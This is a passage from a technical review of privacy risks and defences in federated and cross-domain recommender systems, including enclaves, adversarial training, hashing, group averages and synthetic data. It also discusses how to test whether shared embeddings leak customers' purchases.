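Another option, which takes less computation, is to decrypt the data only inside a protected part of a processor, called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before sending any data, another computer can request attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the exact program the enclave is running. A bookshop could check that the film site's enclave runs only the agreed recommender before sending it the embeddings.

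*TEE-based decentralized recommender systems* (Dhasade, Dresevic and colleagues, 2022) presents REX, a recommender built with SGX, Intel's version of this technology. Users' computers send each other raw ratings instead of model parameters, because only the enclaves can read them. A few ratings are much smaller than a model, so REX trained up to 18 times faster than systems that share parameters and sent about a hundredth as much data. The enclaves slowed it very little.

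The protection depends on the hardware having no serious flaws, and SGX has had several. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read secrets from SGX enclaves, including the keys used for attestation. Intel fixed that flaw but has since dropped SGX from its consumer processors, so a system like REX would be hard to run on people's own computers today. Companies can still use enclaves on servers. They would also have to check what the agreed program outputs, because if the enclave gives the film site a customer's exact scores, the site can calculate the embedding from them.

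## Can embeddings be trained to reveal less?

Training can make a shared vector reveal much less about a chosen trait such as gender, often with little harm to recommendations. Hiding purchases is harder because the information in a vector that helps predict someone's future choices comes from their past ones. Designers have tried keeping more of the learning on the phone, training against a simulated attacker, sharing only part of each vector, and rounding its numbers.

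### Keeping the learning on the phone

To make the private user embedding do more of the work, as it seems to in Fed-LightGCN, Yuan and colleagues add a penalty to each phone's training:

loss = recommendation loss + μ‖V_u − V‖

V is the item table the phone received, V_u is the version it uploads, and the bars denote the distance between them. If μ is large, the phone can fit its user's history with a smaller penalty by changing the user embedding, which it never sends. In each round, the penalty applies only to changes from the latest table, so the shared table can still change a lot over many rounds.

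The table shows the F1 score of the shadow-model attack (random guessing scores about 0.20) and the change in how often the recommender put a test item in its top ten.

| System and data | F1, no penalty | F1, μ = 0.1 | F1, μ = 1 | Change in top-ten hits, μ = 0.1 | Change in top-ten hits, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −2% | −4% |
| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −10% | −10% |
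| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.32 | −2% | −3% |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0% | −5% |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −5% | −21% |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.33 | +7% | −10% |

On Fed-NCF this is far better than adding noise, which gave similar or slightly better protection but lost between 44% and 67% of top-ten hits. For Fed-NCF on Amazon, the attack's F1 never fell below 0.31, although Yuan and colleagues say the penalty reduces the attack to random guessing in all cases. On Steam, Fed-LightGCN did better with a little noise, which lowered the F1 to 0.34 with almost no loss of quality. The penalty lowered it further only at μ = 1, where the recommender lost a fifth of its hits.

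A bigger worry is that a smaller change to the item table can carry the same information. Suppose the penalty shrinks every change tenfold. A film the user watched might then change by (0.03, 0.06) instead of (0.3, 0.6), and a decoy by (−0.04, −0.08) instead of (−0.4, −0.8). The two still point in opposite directions, and the server can multiply by ten. Real training is messier, but the server's operator knows the penalty and could include it in a simulation of the phone. Yuan and colleagues don't report testing such an attack, or the much stronger RAIFLE attack, which came out later. The penalty also doesn't stop the server from comparing the changed rows over several rounds to see which items recur.

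### Training against a simulated attacker

Another approach, adversarial training, includes a simulated attacker in the training process. *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019) is an early example. Its attacker predicts traits such as age and gender from a user's vector and the vectors of items that person has rated or been recommended. The recommender learns to make those predictions fail.

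In the usual form, the two play against each other over one formula:

min over Θ, max over ω: L_rec(Θ) − λ · L_att(Θ, ω)

Θ stands for the recommender's parameters, including the user embeddings, and ω for the attacker's. L_rec is the recommender's loss, and L_att is the attacker's error in predicting the trait. Training adjusts ω to make L_att small, and adjusts Θ to keep L_rec small and L_att large. λ sets how much recommendation quality to give up for a larger L_att.

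Suppose the customer with the embedding (0.5, 0.25) is a woman, and the attacker has learned that customers with a high first number are more likely to be women. The recommender might lower her first number to 0.3. This makes the attacker less sure of her gender, but it also cuts the predicted score of an item at (1, 1) from 0.75 to 0.55.

The recommender should reduce the attacker's accuracy to that of random guessing, but no lower. An attacker that is always wrong about gender is as dangerous as one that is always right, because it can reverse its answers.

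### FedAU2 and the leak in the defence

In *FedAU2*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapt adversarial training to phones with one user each. Their goal, which they call attribute unlearning, is to remove a trait that a model has picked up from behaviour. Each phone changes its user's embedding only if the simulated attacker guesses the user's trait correctly, and the change makes the guess harder. This makes training more stable because the phones don't keep changing embeddings that already fool the attacker.

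The phones train the simulated attacker together, and this creates a new leak. Each phone needs its user's true gender for the training, and the gradient it uploads for the attacker's network depends on that gender. For each possible answer, the gradient in the last layer is:

(predicted probability − 1 if the answer is true, or − 0 if it is false) × h

Here h is the list of numbers entering that layer. If the network predicts a 40% chance that a female user is female, the gradient is −0.6h for "female" and 0.6h for "male". A server that can estimate h, or knows that its entries are positive, can tell which label is correct. In one recommender, an attack on these gradients identified gender with up to 90% accuracy.

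Li and colleagues fix this by multiplying the numbers inside the attacker's network by random factors, some of them negative, so that the signs no longer reveal the answer. This reduced the attack's accuracy to 58%. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, because they had used equal numbers of men and women.

The next table shows how well an attacker with the user embeddings could infer gender. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's accuracy on men and on women, so guessing scores 0.50. The noise method comes from *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022), which found that some parts of a model leak traits more than others and adjusted the noise for each part.

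| Recommender and data | No defence | Noise | FedAU2 | Change in top-ten hits, noise | Change in top-ten hits, FedAU2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNCF, MovieLens | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 | −17% | −6% |
| FedVAE, MovieLens | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 | −22% | −3% |
| FedRAP, MovieLens | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −6% | +1% |
| FedNCF, Last.fm | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −20% | −10% |
| FedVAE, Last.fm | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −21% | −2% |
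| FedRAP, Last.fm | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −9% | 0% |

FedAU2 protects users better than added noise does in nearly every row of the results table, and it lowers recommendation quality much less. It does worst on FedRAP, which keeps a private adjustment for every item instead of one short vector per user, so FedAU2 has to remove user information from many more values.

The test attacker was easy to defend against, though. It was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, almost exactly the design of the simulated attacker FedAU2 had trained against.

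To protect users when companies exchange vectors, Xiong and colleagues mix camouflage into what one domain passes to the other. They report strong protection and little loss of recommendation accuracy on three datasets. The camouflage has to work even against a partner who knows the gender of some shared customers, because that partner can train a new attack model on the camouflaged vectors.

### Attackers trained afterwards

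A recommender trained to resist one attacker may still leak user data to another. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, trained three recommenders adversarially on film and music data, then trained a new attacker on the resulting embeddings. Without a defence, the attacker predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 to 0.75. Adversarial training reduced this to 0.52 to 0.63, so much of the leak usually remained.

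Their own method doesn't use a simulated attacker. It tries to give men's and women's embeddings the same distribution, by minimising:

recommendation loss + η Σ W²(P_i, P*), summed over the groups

P_i is the distribution of embeddings in group i, and P* is a common distribution that lies between the groups. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the points of one distribution would have to move to form the other. With this method, the new attacker scored 0.50 for gender on all three recommenders and both datasets.

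This is a better argument because if the two distributions match, no attacker can infer gender from an embedding alone. In practice, the recommender can match the distributions only for the users it has, and the company must know their genders. The method also needs many users in one place, so a bookshop can use it, but it won't work on a phone with one user.

Matching one trait at a time can also leave combinations exposed. *LEGO* (2025), which removes several traits at once, assumes an attacker that trains a separate model for each trait. Suppose one number in the vector is high for young women and older men, and low for everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the number alone reveals neither gender nor age. But a film site that knows a customer's age can use the number to work out their gender.

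### Hiding gender does not hide purchases

Suppose gender shows up along a single direction in an embedding of 100 numbers, and the bookshop removes that direction completely. An attacker with the item table still has 99 equations about the customer's purchases. If the customer bought only a few books, losing one equation makes it almost no harder to work out which ones.

FedAU2 has the same limitation. In a system like FedNCF, the phones still upload their changes to the item embeddings, and the attacks that reconstruct a user's history from those changes don't depend on the user's gender. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024), which alters the embeddings of a finished model, says it addresses what the model reveals, not what the interaction data would reveal. Someone who reconstructs a customer's purchases from another source can still guess the customer's gender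 from them.

### Splitting vectors into shared and private parts

A bookshop could also keep part of each vector to itself. *FedDCSR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) splits what a company learns about a user into a shared part and a domain-only part. If someone likes action stories in every medium but also reads professional books, the taste for action belongs in the shared part and the interest in professional books belongs in the domain-only part.

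Write Z_s for the shared part, Z_e for the domain-only part, S for the user's history and Z_g for the average of the companies' shared parts. Training minimises:

α I(Z_s; Z_e) − β I(Z_s; Z_g) − γ I(Z_e; S)

*I* denotes mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. The first term makes the two parts different, the second makes the shared part similar across companies, and the third keeps the domain-only part informative about the history. A server averages the shared parts and sends the average back to every company.

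This withholds some information, but even a perfect split wouldn't reliably protect privacy, because it sorts information by usefulness, not sensitivity. Someone expecting a baby may buy both parenting books and baby clothes, so the pregnancy would belong in the shared part. The guide to divorce law might stay private, but only if it doesn't help predict anything at the other companies.

The first term also works partly against privacy. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by expanding it into a limit on what each part holds and a reward for reconstructing the history from the two parts together. The reward therefore favors keeping in the shared part whatever the other part lacks. Averaging adds little protection when there are few companies. With only two, either can recover the other's vector exactly by subtracting its own contribution from the average.

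The FedDCSR experiments measured recommendation quality and didn't include an attack. With films, books and games, FedDCSR's mean reciprocal rank was 0.114, compared with 0.079 for the best competing federated system. The same kind of model trained by each company alone scored 0.106, which suggests that sharing wasn't the main source of the improvement. FedDCSR is therefore a way to stop one company's peculiarities from spoiling another's recommendations, and any privacy it gives is a side effect that nobody has measured.

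### Rounding vectors to a few bits

Coarsening a vector limits how much it can hold. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a few levels, and the hashing in Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *HashVFL*, keeps only the sign. In their version of vertical federated learning, the sender:

1. shifts and scales each number so that about half the records fall above zero;
2. replaces it with +1 or −1, so that (0.7, −0.2, 0.1, −1.3) becomes (1, −1, 1, −1);
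3. sends only this code.

A number's sign doesn't change when the number changes slightly, so ordinary training would get a gradient of zero. Qiu and colleagues solve this by passing the gradient back as if the number hadn't been reduced to its sign.

The experiments used the shortest codes that could tell the classes apart, four bits for ten kinds of photograph and one bit for a yes-or-no question. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 76.2% to 70.8%. On a dataset of ad clicks, it rose from 70.7% to 72.9%, but the undefended version sent only one ordinary number per record, so the ad-click result doesn't show how much accuracy a platform would lose by giving up a full embedding.

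Short codes limit how much an attacker can learn, because a code of k bits can make the attacker's best guess at a secret at most 2ᵏ times as likely to be right. If the attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of naming someone's whole history, one bit can raise that to at most two in a million. This limit holds against any later attack, which neither the penalty of Yuan and colleagues nor adversarial training can guarantee.

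The limit offers much less protection for a single purchase. One bit can reveal whether someone bought a pregnancy test, if the bit happens to encode that. The codes also reveal more over the course of training, because the sender's model keeps changing. Qiu and colleagues made 30 passes through the data, so a one-bit code could reveal up to 30 bits about each record.

In reconstruction tests on images, an attacker who knew both the sender's model and the code recovered nothing recognisable. Hashing protected labels less well, partly because the training rewards codes that match a preset code for each label. With 16-bit codes, the success rate of an attack that guesses labels from the sender's side fell from 95.1% to 85.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 72.3% to 69.2% on ad clicks and from 70.1% to 69.9% on the photographs. Hashing also doesn't coarsen the gradients that come back to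 the sender, which can reveal who bought something.

The bookshop could treat its user embeddings the same way. In the earlier example with four items, a customer who had used items 1 and 3 had the embedding (0.5, 0.25), which only two of the 16 possible histories could produce. If the bookshop revealed only that both numbers were above zero, seven histories would fit. Six of those include item 3, so an attacker who considered every history equally likely would still be 86% sure that the customer had used it.

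The signs of 100 numbers make 100 bits, which is enough in principle to identify a set of eight books from a real catalogue of 10,000, but not a set of nine if all sets are equally likely. Coarsening therefore protects heavy readers more than people who have bought only a few books.

### Why useful vectors leak

Within one recommender, the training that makes embeddings useful also tends to make them leak user data. Training raises the scores of items the user has already chosen, and new items score well because their vectors resemble those of the chosen items. Shops often have to remove past purchases from a recommendation list because they would otherwise appear near the top. An attacker can skip that step and treat the top-ranked items as likely past purchases.

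Between companies the overlap is looser, but it doesn't go away. If the bookshop calculates a vector only from someone's book history, then:

I(film choices; vector) ≤ I(book history; vector)

The film site can use the vector to predict the customer's taste in films only because the vector contains information about their books, so a vector that revealed nothing about the books would be useless.

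However, the amount of useful information may be small. Knowing whether a customer likes horror provides at most one bit, while identifying ten books from a catalogue of 10,000 takes about 111 bits. A film site could therefore learn something valuable without being able to name a single book the customer bought. The inequality guarantees some leakage, but not that it includes the purchases the customer most wants to hide.

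Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* about vectors meant to serve one task and reveal nothing else. Suppose a vector raises the chance of predicting the right answer to its task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Then there is some other attribute for which an attacker's best guess is at least 1.6 times as likely to be right with the vector as without it, even if the attacker already knows the answer to the task. The proof assumes that no input completely rules out any answer, which seems reasonable for recommendations because nobody's history makes it certain whether they will watch a film.

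The theorem doesn't specify which attribute leaks, so it could be a contrived one that nobody cares about. But Stadler and colleagues also found that ordinary attributes leak in experiments on photographs of faces. They trained networks to recognise one attribute, such as smiling, and then suppressed whichever other attribute leaked most. Each time, another attribute leaked more than the vector helped with its task. They also show that local differential privacy meets their definition of a vector that reveals nothing else, so aiming for that definition can't avoid the loss of usefulness that noise causes.

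### What would show that the two can be separated

The most convincing evidence would be an attack that fails to recover purchases while the recommendations stay good. After the bookshop had finished training its protected vectors, a researcher would give a new attacker the bookshop's item table, full details of the defence and some customers' book histories, then test whether it could identify the books other customers had bought.

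An attacker with the protected vectors should do no better than one with only the film recommendations, which the film site will have anyway. The film site should also keep most of the improvement it gets from unprotected vectors. Finally, the protected vectors should reveal less than shorter vectors, or vectors with ordinary noise, that give equally good recommendations. Otherwise the training may only be discarding information, which these simpler methods also do.

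The designers would need to report results for rarely bought books separately, because a vector could hide most purchases and still reveal the unusual ones. Even then, the results would cover only the attackers tested. To cover the rest, the designers would need a limit on leakage that holds for any attacker, such as a short code or a small ε, and would have to show that the film site still benefits with that limit in place.

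## Can companies share something other than user embeddings?

A bookshop could replace its customer embeddings with averages over groups of customers, a model trained on codes for its books, a program that generates artificial purchase histories, or its recommender's predictions. All of these still carry some information from customers' purchases. Averages over large groups and vectors computed from public text probably reveal the least, but few designers of these methods have tested what an attacker could recover.

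### Averages over groups of customers

In *FedPCL-CDR*, each company trains an embedding of 64 numbers for every customer and then sorts the customers into 10 groups with similar embeddings. The average embedding in a group is its prototype. In each round of training:

1. The company picks the groups that contain at least one overlapping user, adds noise to their prototypes and uploads them. It also uploads a list of the overlapping users in each group.
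2. For each group, the server averages the prototypes of all groups, at any company, that have some of the same overlapping users.
3. Each company trains its customers' embeddings to move closer to the average for their own group and away from the averages for other groups.

The groups include customers who have an account with only one company, so the method needs few overlapping users. In a test with phone accessories and sports goods, it ranked the right item in the top ten of 100 for 55.0% of phone customers when the companies had 655 users in common, and for 52.2% when they had 196. The rate for PriCDR, which relies on matched customers, fell from 35.5% to 20.4%.

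*Federated User Preference Modeling for Privacy-Preserving Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system, FUPM, which has no fixed groups. For each customer, the company averages the embeddings of customers with "identical interactions", adds noise and uploads the result. The phrase probably means customers who have used some of the same items, because if it meant identical histories, most averages would cover a single person. The basic version assumes that every customer has an account with every company.

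Both designs rely partly on the claim that averaging is irreversible, which is true of a single average but not always of several that overlap. Suppose a company publishes the average embeddings of three pairs of customers: Ana and Ben, Ana and Cleo, and Ben and Cleo. Adding the first two averages and subtracting the third gives Ana's embedding exactly. FUPM uploads as many averages as there are customers, so without noise, someone who knew who was in each average could often solve for every embedding. The server would first have to work out the groups, which depend on private histories.

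### Subtracting one average from the next

An attacker can also compare averages over time. Suppose ten customers have the average embedding (0.40, 0.20). An eleventh joins, and the average becomes (0.45, 0.15). If the other ten embeddings haven't changed, the newcomer's must be:

11 × (0.45, 0.15) − 10 × (0.40, 0.20) = (0.95, −0.35)

An attacker who knows a group's size and which customer joined it can estimate that customer's embedding by comparing the group's average before and after. The estimate is less accurate during training, when everyone's embedding changes, so the risk is greater once a company has finished training and only refreshes its averages as customers join. In FedPCL-CDR, the server can see from the lists which overlapping users have changed groups, but not which other customers have.

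Noise protects the newcomer's embedding much better in a large group, because the attacker has to multiply each average by the group size before subtracting, which also multiplies the noise. The table shows the error in the attacker's estimate of the embedding when the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each number in each average. In the last column, the company has published each average 100 times with fresh noise.

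| Customers before the newcomer | Error after one release of each average | Error after 100 releases of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 14 | 1.4 |

In the FedPCL-CDR experiments, the companies had between 1,193 and 13,058 customers, so an average group had between about 120 and 1,300. But the clustering method sets no minimum size, and people with unusual tastes can end up in small groups. FedPCL-CDR uploads the prototype of any group with an overlapping user, however small the group. A company could easily fix this by withholding the prototypes of small groups.

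The lists of overlapping users may be a bigger problem, because the noise doesn't cover them. Each list reveals to the server's operator which of a company's groups a customer belongs to. If the operator knows that several people in one group have just had a baby, it can guess that others on the list have too.

### What the noise guarantees, and what it costs

Both systems clip each average to a maximum size C, add Laplace noise of scale η and give the privacy budget as:

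ε ≤ 2C/η

FUPM uses Laplace noise but clips the Euclidean length instead of the sum of the absolute values, which can be 16 times as large for 256 numbers. Pham and colleagues pointed out the same flaw in a search-ranking system. With the settings Wang and colleagues recommend (C = 0.1 and η = 0.3), the formula gives an ε of 0.67, but the correct limit for one average is about 10.7. FedPCL-CDR uses ε = 4 and doesn't state how it measures size. If it also uses Euclidean length, the correct figure is 32. Both systems upload new averages every round, which raises the total ε further.

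The actual leak from a large group may still be small, because these limits allow for someone replacing the entire average, but one customer among 500 usually shifts it only slightly. If a company clipped each customer's embedding before averaging, it could give each member of a fixed group of 500 the same guarantee with 1/500 of the noise.

Less noise would help, because the current amount can cancel most of the benefit of sharing. The table shows how often FUPM ranked the right item in the top ten when a book service and a music service worked together.

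| Version of FUPM | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing between companies | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Sharing with noise | 51.9% | 36.3% |
| Sharing without noise | 60.4% | 49.0% |

The result was much better with three Amazon categories (sports, clothing and phones), where sharing with noise raised top-ten hits by 25% to 31%. In FedPCL-CDR, adding noise lowered top-ten hits by 1% to 28%, depending on the data. Its experiments don't include a version without prototypes, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit of sharing them remained.

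The evidence for privacy is weak in both cases. FedPCL-CDR tests whether an attacker can rebuild embeddings, but not whether an attacker can recover purchases. Wang and colleagues argue from FUPM's design that it protects privacy, but they run no attack. Their "empirical study of privacy" measures only how noise affects the recommendations.

### Item codes from public text

Companies can also connect their recommenders through item descriptions, without matching any customers. *FedCGR* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, August 2026) proposes giving every item a short code that means the same thing at every company. A language model turns the item's title, category and description into a list of 768 numbers. The system then finds the nearest of 256 reference vectors, records its index, and subtracts that vector from the list. It repeats this on the remainder with a second and a third set of reference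 vectors.

For example, a space novel might have the text vector (0.9, 0.4). The nearest vector in the first set is number 17, at (1, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, −0.1). The vector nearest to that remainder in the second set is number 203, at (−0.1, 0), which leaves (0, −0.1). Number 5 in the third set matches that exactly, so the novel's code is 17-203-5. A film about space might have a code that also starts with 17.

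Each company trains a model that takes the codes of the items a customer has used and predicts the next item's code, one number at a time. The company then looks up the predicted code in its own catalogue. The reference vectors don't change during this training, so the companies don't have to align their own embeddings, and each company's purchase histories stay with that company.

The codes reveal nothing about customers, but the model learns from purchases. In every round, each company uploads about 5.1 million of the model's parameters and a prototype, which is the average of the model's internal vectors for a sample of customers. The server uses the prototypes to give each company a mix of everyone's parameters, weighted toward companies whose customers behave similarly.

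Liu and colleagues say plainly that they don't claim differential privacy, and they run no attack.

### What the trained parameters may reveal

The leak from changed rows, which *Dual Personalization on Federated Recommendation* (2023) also warns about, is probably minor for FedCGR because it has only 768 code numbers, and a company with thousands of customers is likely to use nearly all of them.

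Memorisation is a more serious worry. If only one customer has bought an unusual series of items, the model may learn to predict the last item from the others. A server operator who knew the customer's earlier purchases could enter the codes for those items and check whether the model predicts a surprising item with high confidence. The attack might fail because the operator lacks the parts of the model that stay with the company. The operator would also have to rule out that many customers follow the same pattern.

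Liu and colleagues suggest that companies could add secure aggregation, but this would be harder than it sounds, because the server makes a different mix for each company. Suppose two companies upload the parameters A and B, and the server can see only the two mixes:

first mix = 0.7A + 0.3B

second mix = 0.4A + 0.6B

Doubling the first mix and subtracting the second gives A. The companies would have to keep the server from seeing both mixes, and even then each could subtract its own parameters from the mix it received.

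In some designs, companies share whole trained models without mixing their parameters. In *Federated Mixture-of-Expert for Non-Overlapped Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have each company download the others' models, and describe such models as safer to share than embeddings. That may be true on average, but a partner with a complete copy of a model can test it for memorised user histories as often as it likes.

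### Earlier systems based on item text

Two earlier systems share less. In *Prompt-enhanced Federated Content Representation Learning for Cross-domain Recommendation*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) also turn item descriptions into codes, but the companies upload only the gradients for a table of code embeddings and keep the rest of the model private.

Each company rounds these gradients and randomly replaces some of them. The formula as written replaces between 68% and 78% of the numbers across the settings tried. It also adds more randomness as ε rises, although a higher ε normally means less. A bigger weakness is that it randomises each number separately. The table in one experiment had about 3.7 million numbers, so a limit on what each number reveals puts only a very weak limit on what the whole upload reveals.

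In *Federated Semantic Learning for Privacy-preserving Cross-domain Recommendation*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) have both companies upload vectors computed from item descriptions. The server groups similar items from both companies and sends back the centre of each item's group. They chose vectors over codes because turning text into codes loses detail.

The uploaded vectors are indirectly connected to users' interactions, although Lu and colleagues say they have no connection. Each vector is a weighted average of three layers of a public language model, and the weights depend on item embeddings that the company learned from purchases. The server can compute the three layers itself and solve for the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the server learns only two new numbers per item in each round, or ten over the five rounds the system used, far fewer than the 300 in a full item embedding.

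### Artificial customer data

A company can also train a model to imitate its data and send that model instead. *PPGenCDR* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with two competing neural networks. The generator takes a customer's ID and some random numbers, and produces a made-up rating for every item. The discriminator takes a customer's ID with either real or made-up ratings, and learns to distinguish between the two. The generator learns to produce ratings that the discriminator classifies as real. The company then sends the generator to its partner, which can use it to produce as many artificial histories as it wants.

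These artificial histories describe real people. Each customer has only one real history, so a perfectly trained generator would reproduce it exactly. A film site could run the bookshop's generator 1,000 times for the same customer, average the results and treat the highest-rated books as likely purchases. A generator that didn't use IDs would be safer, but it could still memorise an unusual history and couldn't help the film site with any particular customer.

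The protection therefore has to come from noise, which Liao and colleagues add while training the discriminator. They prove a limit for each training step:

ε = 2Nα/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

N is the number of customers in a batch, σ is the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit, and α can be any number above 1, so the company picks the value that gives the lowest ε. The first term adds up over the training steps. For example, with N = 100, σ = 100 and δ = 1/100,000, ε is about 1 after one step and about 50 after 1,000. ε stops growing once training ends, however often the partner runs the generator.

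However, the proof seems to have a gap. It assumes that noise has been added to everything the generator learns about the real ratings. The discriminator's gradient is a product of two factors that both depend on the real ratings, but Liao and colleagues add noise only to the first. In the simplest discriminator, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results, the second factor is the customer's list of ratings. If the system works as written, the stated ε may not hold.

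### Predictions

In distillation, one model is trained to match another model's predictions. A bookshop and a film site that both sell audiobooks could exchange their predicted scores for shared customers. Each would then train its recommender to match the other's scores as well as its own data. Guo and colleagues mention one such system, FedPDD, which is meant for companies with few overlapping users and trains offline to limit leaks.

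A film site that has the audiobooks' vectors and enough dot-product scores can calculate the customer's embedding, as with the scores from an encrypted recommender. Twenty scores would leave most of a 100-number embedding undetermined, but an attacker with the full item table could still search for a short purchase history that fits those scores.

Memorisation matters here too, because recommenders tend to give higher scores to items they trained on. Suppose two guides to divorce law have almost the same buyers and descriptions, and the bookshop's model gives a customer a score of 0.98 for one and 0.40 for the other. The most likely explanation is that the customer bought the first. The bookshop can reduce this risk by rounding the scores, sending only a few, and leaving out items the customer has already bought. But if it leaves out only the purchased items, the gaps in the list will reveal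 them.

### How the substitutes compare

The experiments used different data and tests, so the table compares each system with a version that shares nothing, if the researchers reported one.

| System | What companies share | Overlapping users needed | Change in top-ten hits from sharing | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedPCL-CDR* | Noisy group averages and user lists | Some | Not reported | Attack on embeddings, not purchases |
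| FUPM | A noisy average for each customer | All, in the basic version | +1% to +31% | Design and noise, no attack |
| FedCGR | Model parameters and an average | None | 0% to +29% for a simpler version | Design only, no attack |
| Guo and colleagues | Randomised gradients for item codes | None | +1% to +3% | Design and randomisation |
| Lu and colleagues | Item vectors from text | None | +1% to +2% | Design only, no attack |
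| PPGenCDR | A generator of artificial ratings | All | Not comparable | A limit for each training step, with a possible gap |

Lu and colleagues' vectors contain the least information about customers, but sharing them also helps the least. When the researchers removed all 9,577 overlapping users from one pair of datasets, top-ten hits rose slightly, so the small benefit doesn't depend on matching users across datasets.

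FedCGR's larger gains are harder to interpret. The figures in the table come from a basic code-based model that companies trained together by simple averaging. The full system did better, but much of its advantage came from purchase data that each company kept to itself. Without those data, its score on a standard measure of ranking quality fell by about 13%. For beauty products in one test, an ordinary recommender that one company trained alone put the right item in the top ten for 19.1% of customers, while FedCGR did so for 16.2%. A company should therefore check what it would gain from sharing before accepting even a small risk to its customers.

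## How should protection be tested, and do the results carry over to real companies?

A convincing test would show that an attacker who knows the defence can't identify a customer's purchases any better with the protected embedding than without it. This should hold even for the customers who are easiest to expose. No cross-domain system described so far has passed such a test. Most experiments also split one shop's data into simulated companies, which makes it harder to tell what would happen between real ones.

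### Accuracy and guessing

Suppose a customer has bought 50 of a shop's 10,000 books. An attacker who guesses "not bought" for every book is right 99.5% of the time but identifies none of the purchases. An attacker who picks one book at random has a 0.5% chance of picking one the customer bought. Neither attacker has any information about the customer, so a high accuracy or a low success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline.

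The table compares four attackers. It assumes that each of the 50 bestsellers has sold to 10% of customers.

| Attacker | Correct books named | Accuracy over all books | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names nothing | 0 | 99.5% | 0 |
| Names 50 random books | 0.25 on average | 99.0% | 0.005 |
| Names the 50 bestsellers | 5 on average | 99.1% | 0.10 |
| Names 50 books and gets half right | 25 | 99.5% | 0.50 |

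The attacker who recovers half the history has the same accuracy as the one who finds nothing. Their F1 scores differ because F1 doesn't count the thousands of books that the customer didn't buy and the attacker didn't name.

Guessing the bestsellers is a fair baseline because anyone can do it from a public sales chart. In this example it scores 20 times as high as random guessing, so an attack with an F1 of 0.10 could look impressive compared with random guessing even if the embedding contributed nothing. A low score can also make a real leak look harmless. FedCRF's attack scored low, but still well above a crude baseline.

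A partner company often has more data than the sales chart. If the film site already has a customer's age and viewing history, the baseline should be its best guess from that data. The leak is how much the guess improves when the same attacker also gets the embedding.

He et al. point out a related problem with membership inference. A recommender can give a high score to an item the user never interacted with, because the item is popular or because people with similar taste chose it. They suggest training the recommender with and without a given interaction and comparing its behaviour, while controlling for popularity and taste. This isolates the effect of one record. It doesn't cover everything a partner could learn, though, because someone's other purchases may reveal a pregnancy even if the recommender was never trained on their purchase of a pregnancy test.

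### The customers at greatest risk

An average score can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of purchases with certainty and can only guess at the rest. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a real purchase above an item the user didn't buy, is 0.505. That is barely better than a coin toss, even though the people who made the identified purchases have no protection for them.

He and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the true positive rate (the share of real interactions the attack finds) at a fixed false positive rate (the share of other items it wrongly names). They suggest false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. Suppose an attack finds 20 of the books belonging to the customer with 50. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also names about 100 wrong books, so only one in six of the books it names is correct. At 0.1%, it names about 10 wrong books, so two in three are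 correct.

They also describe a privacy score for a single record:

score = ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

An attack that finds the record 50% of the time with a false positive rate of 1% gives that record a score of 3.9. The score is comparable to the ε of differential privacy. If a system guaranteed ε = 1 for that record, with a negligible δ, no attack could find it more than about 2.7% of the time at that false positive rate. A high score can therefore show that a claimed guarantee is false, but a low score may only mean that the attack was poor.

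Researchers should recalculate these scores after any attempt to protect the most exposed users. He and colleagues describe a "privacy onion effect", in which removing high-risk users from the training data raises the scores of some who remain.

Many experiments leave out the users for whom testing privacy protection matters most. *FedPCL-CDR*, the system that shares group averages, drops every user and item with fewer than 10 interactions. This excludes the shortest histories and the rarest items, which are usually the easiest to expose.

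### An attacker who knows the defence

Testers should state whether the attacker has the item table, how many customers' histories it knows, how many messages it sees and whether it knows how the defence works. Companies should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because a partner usually helps to set up the system.

Testers have to adapt the attack to the defence, for example by scaling shrunken updates back up or by training a new attack model on the finished embeddings.

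The same attack should also succeed against the system without the defence. Otherwise, its failure against the protected version may only mean that the attack doesn't work. Researchers should then improve the attack until further effort stops helping, much as they tune their own recommender.

### Two published tests

*FedPCL-CDR* tests privacy by measuring how inaccurately an attacker reconstructs user embeddings from intercepted messages. In the experiment with phone accessories and sports goods, the attacker's mean squared error for phone customers was 8.72, compared with 5.12 for P2FCDR, which sends noisy user embeddings. The error was also highest for FedPCL-CDR on the other three datasets. The researchers conclude that FedPCL-CDR protects privacy best.

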